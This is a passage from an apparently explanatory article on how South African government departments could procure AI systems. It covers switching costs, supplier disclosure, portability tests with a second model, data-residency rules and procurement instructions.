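Suppose one company offers a department an AI system for R50 million, and switching to another supplier later would cost R20 million. A second company asks R54 million, but switching would cost only R4 million. The first offer is R4 million cheaper if the department stays, but R12 million more expensive if it has to switch. The second offer is therefore better if the chance of having to switch is more than one in four. Officials can't make this comparison unless bidders have to state the cost of switching.

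The same rule could require each bidder to disclose who ultimately owns it, where its chips come from, and which governments could interrupt the service. It would apply equally to Microsoft and Huawei. A ban on one country's companies would be simpler but hard to reconcile with Malatsi's position.

Portability means being able to move data and software to another supplier without starting again. For AI, a department also needs to know whether another model can do the work. A provincial health department that uses AI to sort patients' letters could keep 500 letters its staff have already sorted correctly. Once a year it could run them through a second model and compare the results. If the second model did nearly as well, the department would know it could switch, and could say so when it next negotiated the price.

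South Africa could copy some of this from Europe. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. A similar duty in South Africa would probably need legislation to protect private customers as well as the state.

Rules on where data is kept are further along. The Protection of Personal Information Act limits transfers of personal data abroad through conditions such as adequate protection where the data is received or the person's consent. The 2024 National Policy on Data and Cloud calls for data that bears on national security to stay in South Africa. Location alone doesn't determine who controls the data, so a good contract would also cover encryption keys, backups and access by the supplier's staff abroad.

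These measures would slow purchases down, and DLA Piper warned that public procurement would have to become faster if South Africa wanted to build AI infrastructure at the necessary speed. The government could limit the full requirements to large contracts and essential services, so that a school buying a R20,000 subscription to a translation tool wouldn't need the national government to approve an exit plan.

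TechCentral reported in November that MPs had considered a dedicated AI Act. An act could impose duties on suppliers that a policy can't, but it would take longer. The government doesn't need to wait for an act or a policy to set terms for its own purchases. The Treasury can issue binding procurement instructions to national and provincial departments, and the State IT Agency can put exit terms into the contracts it negotiates.
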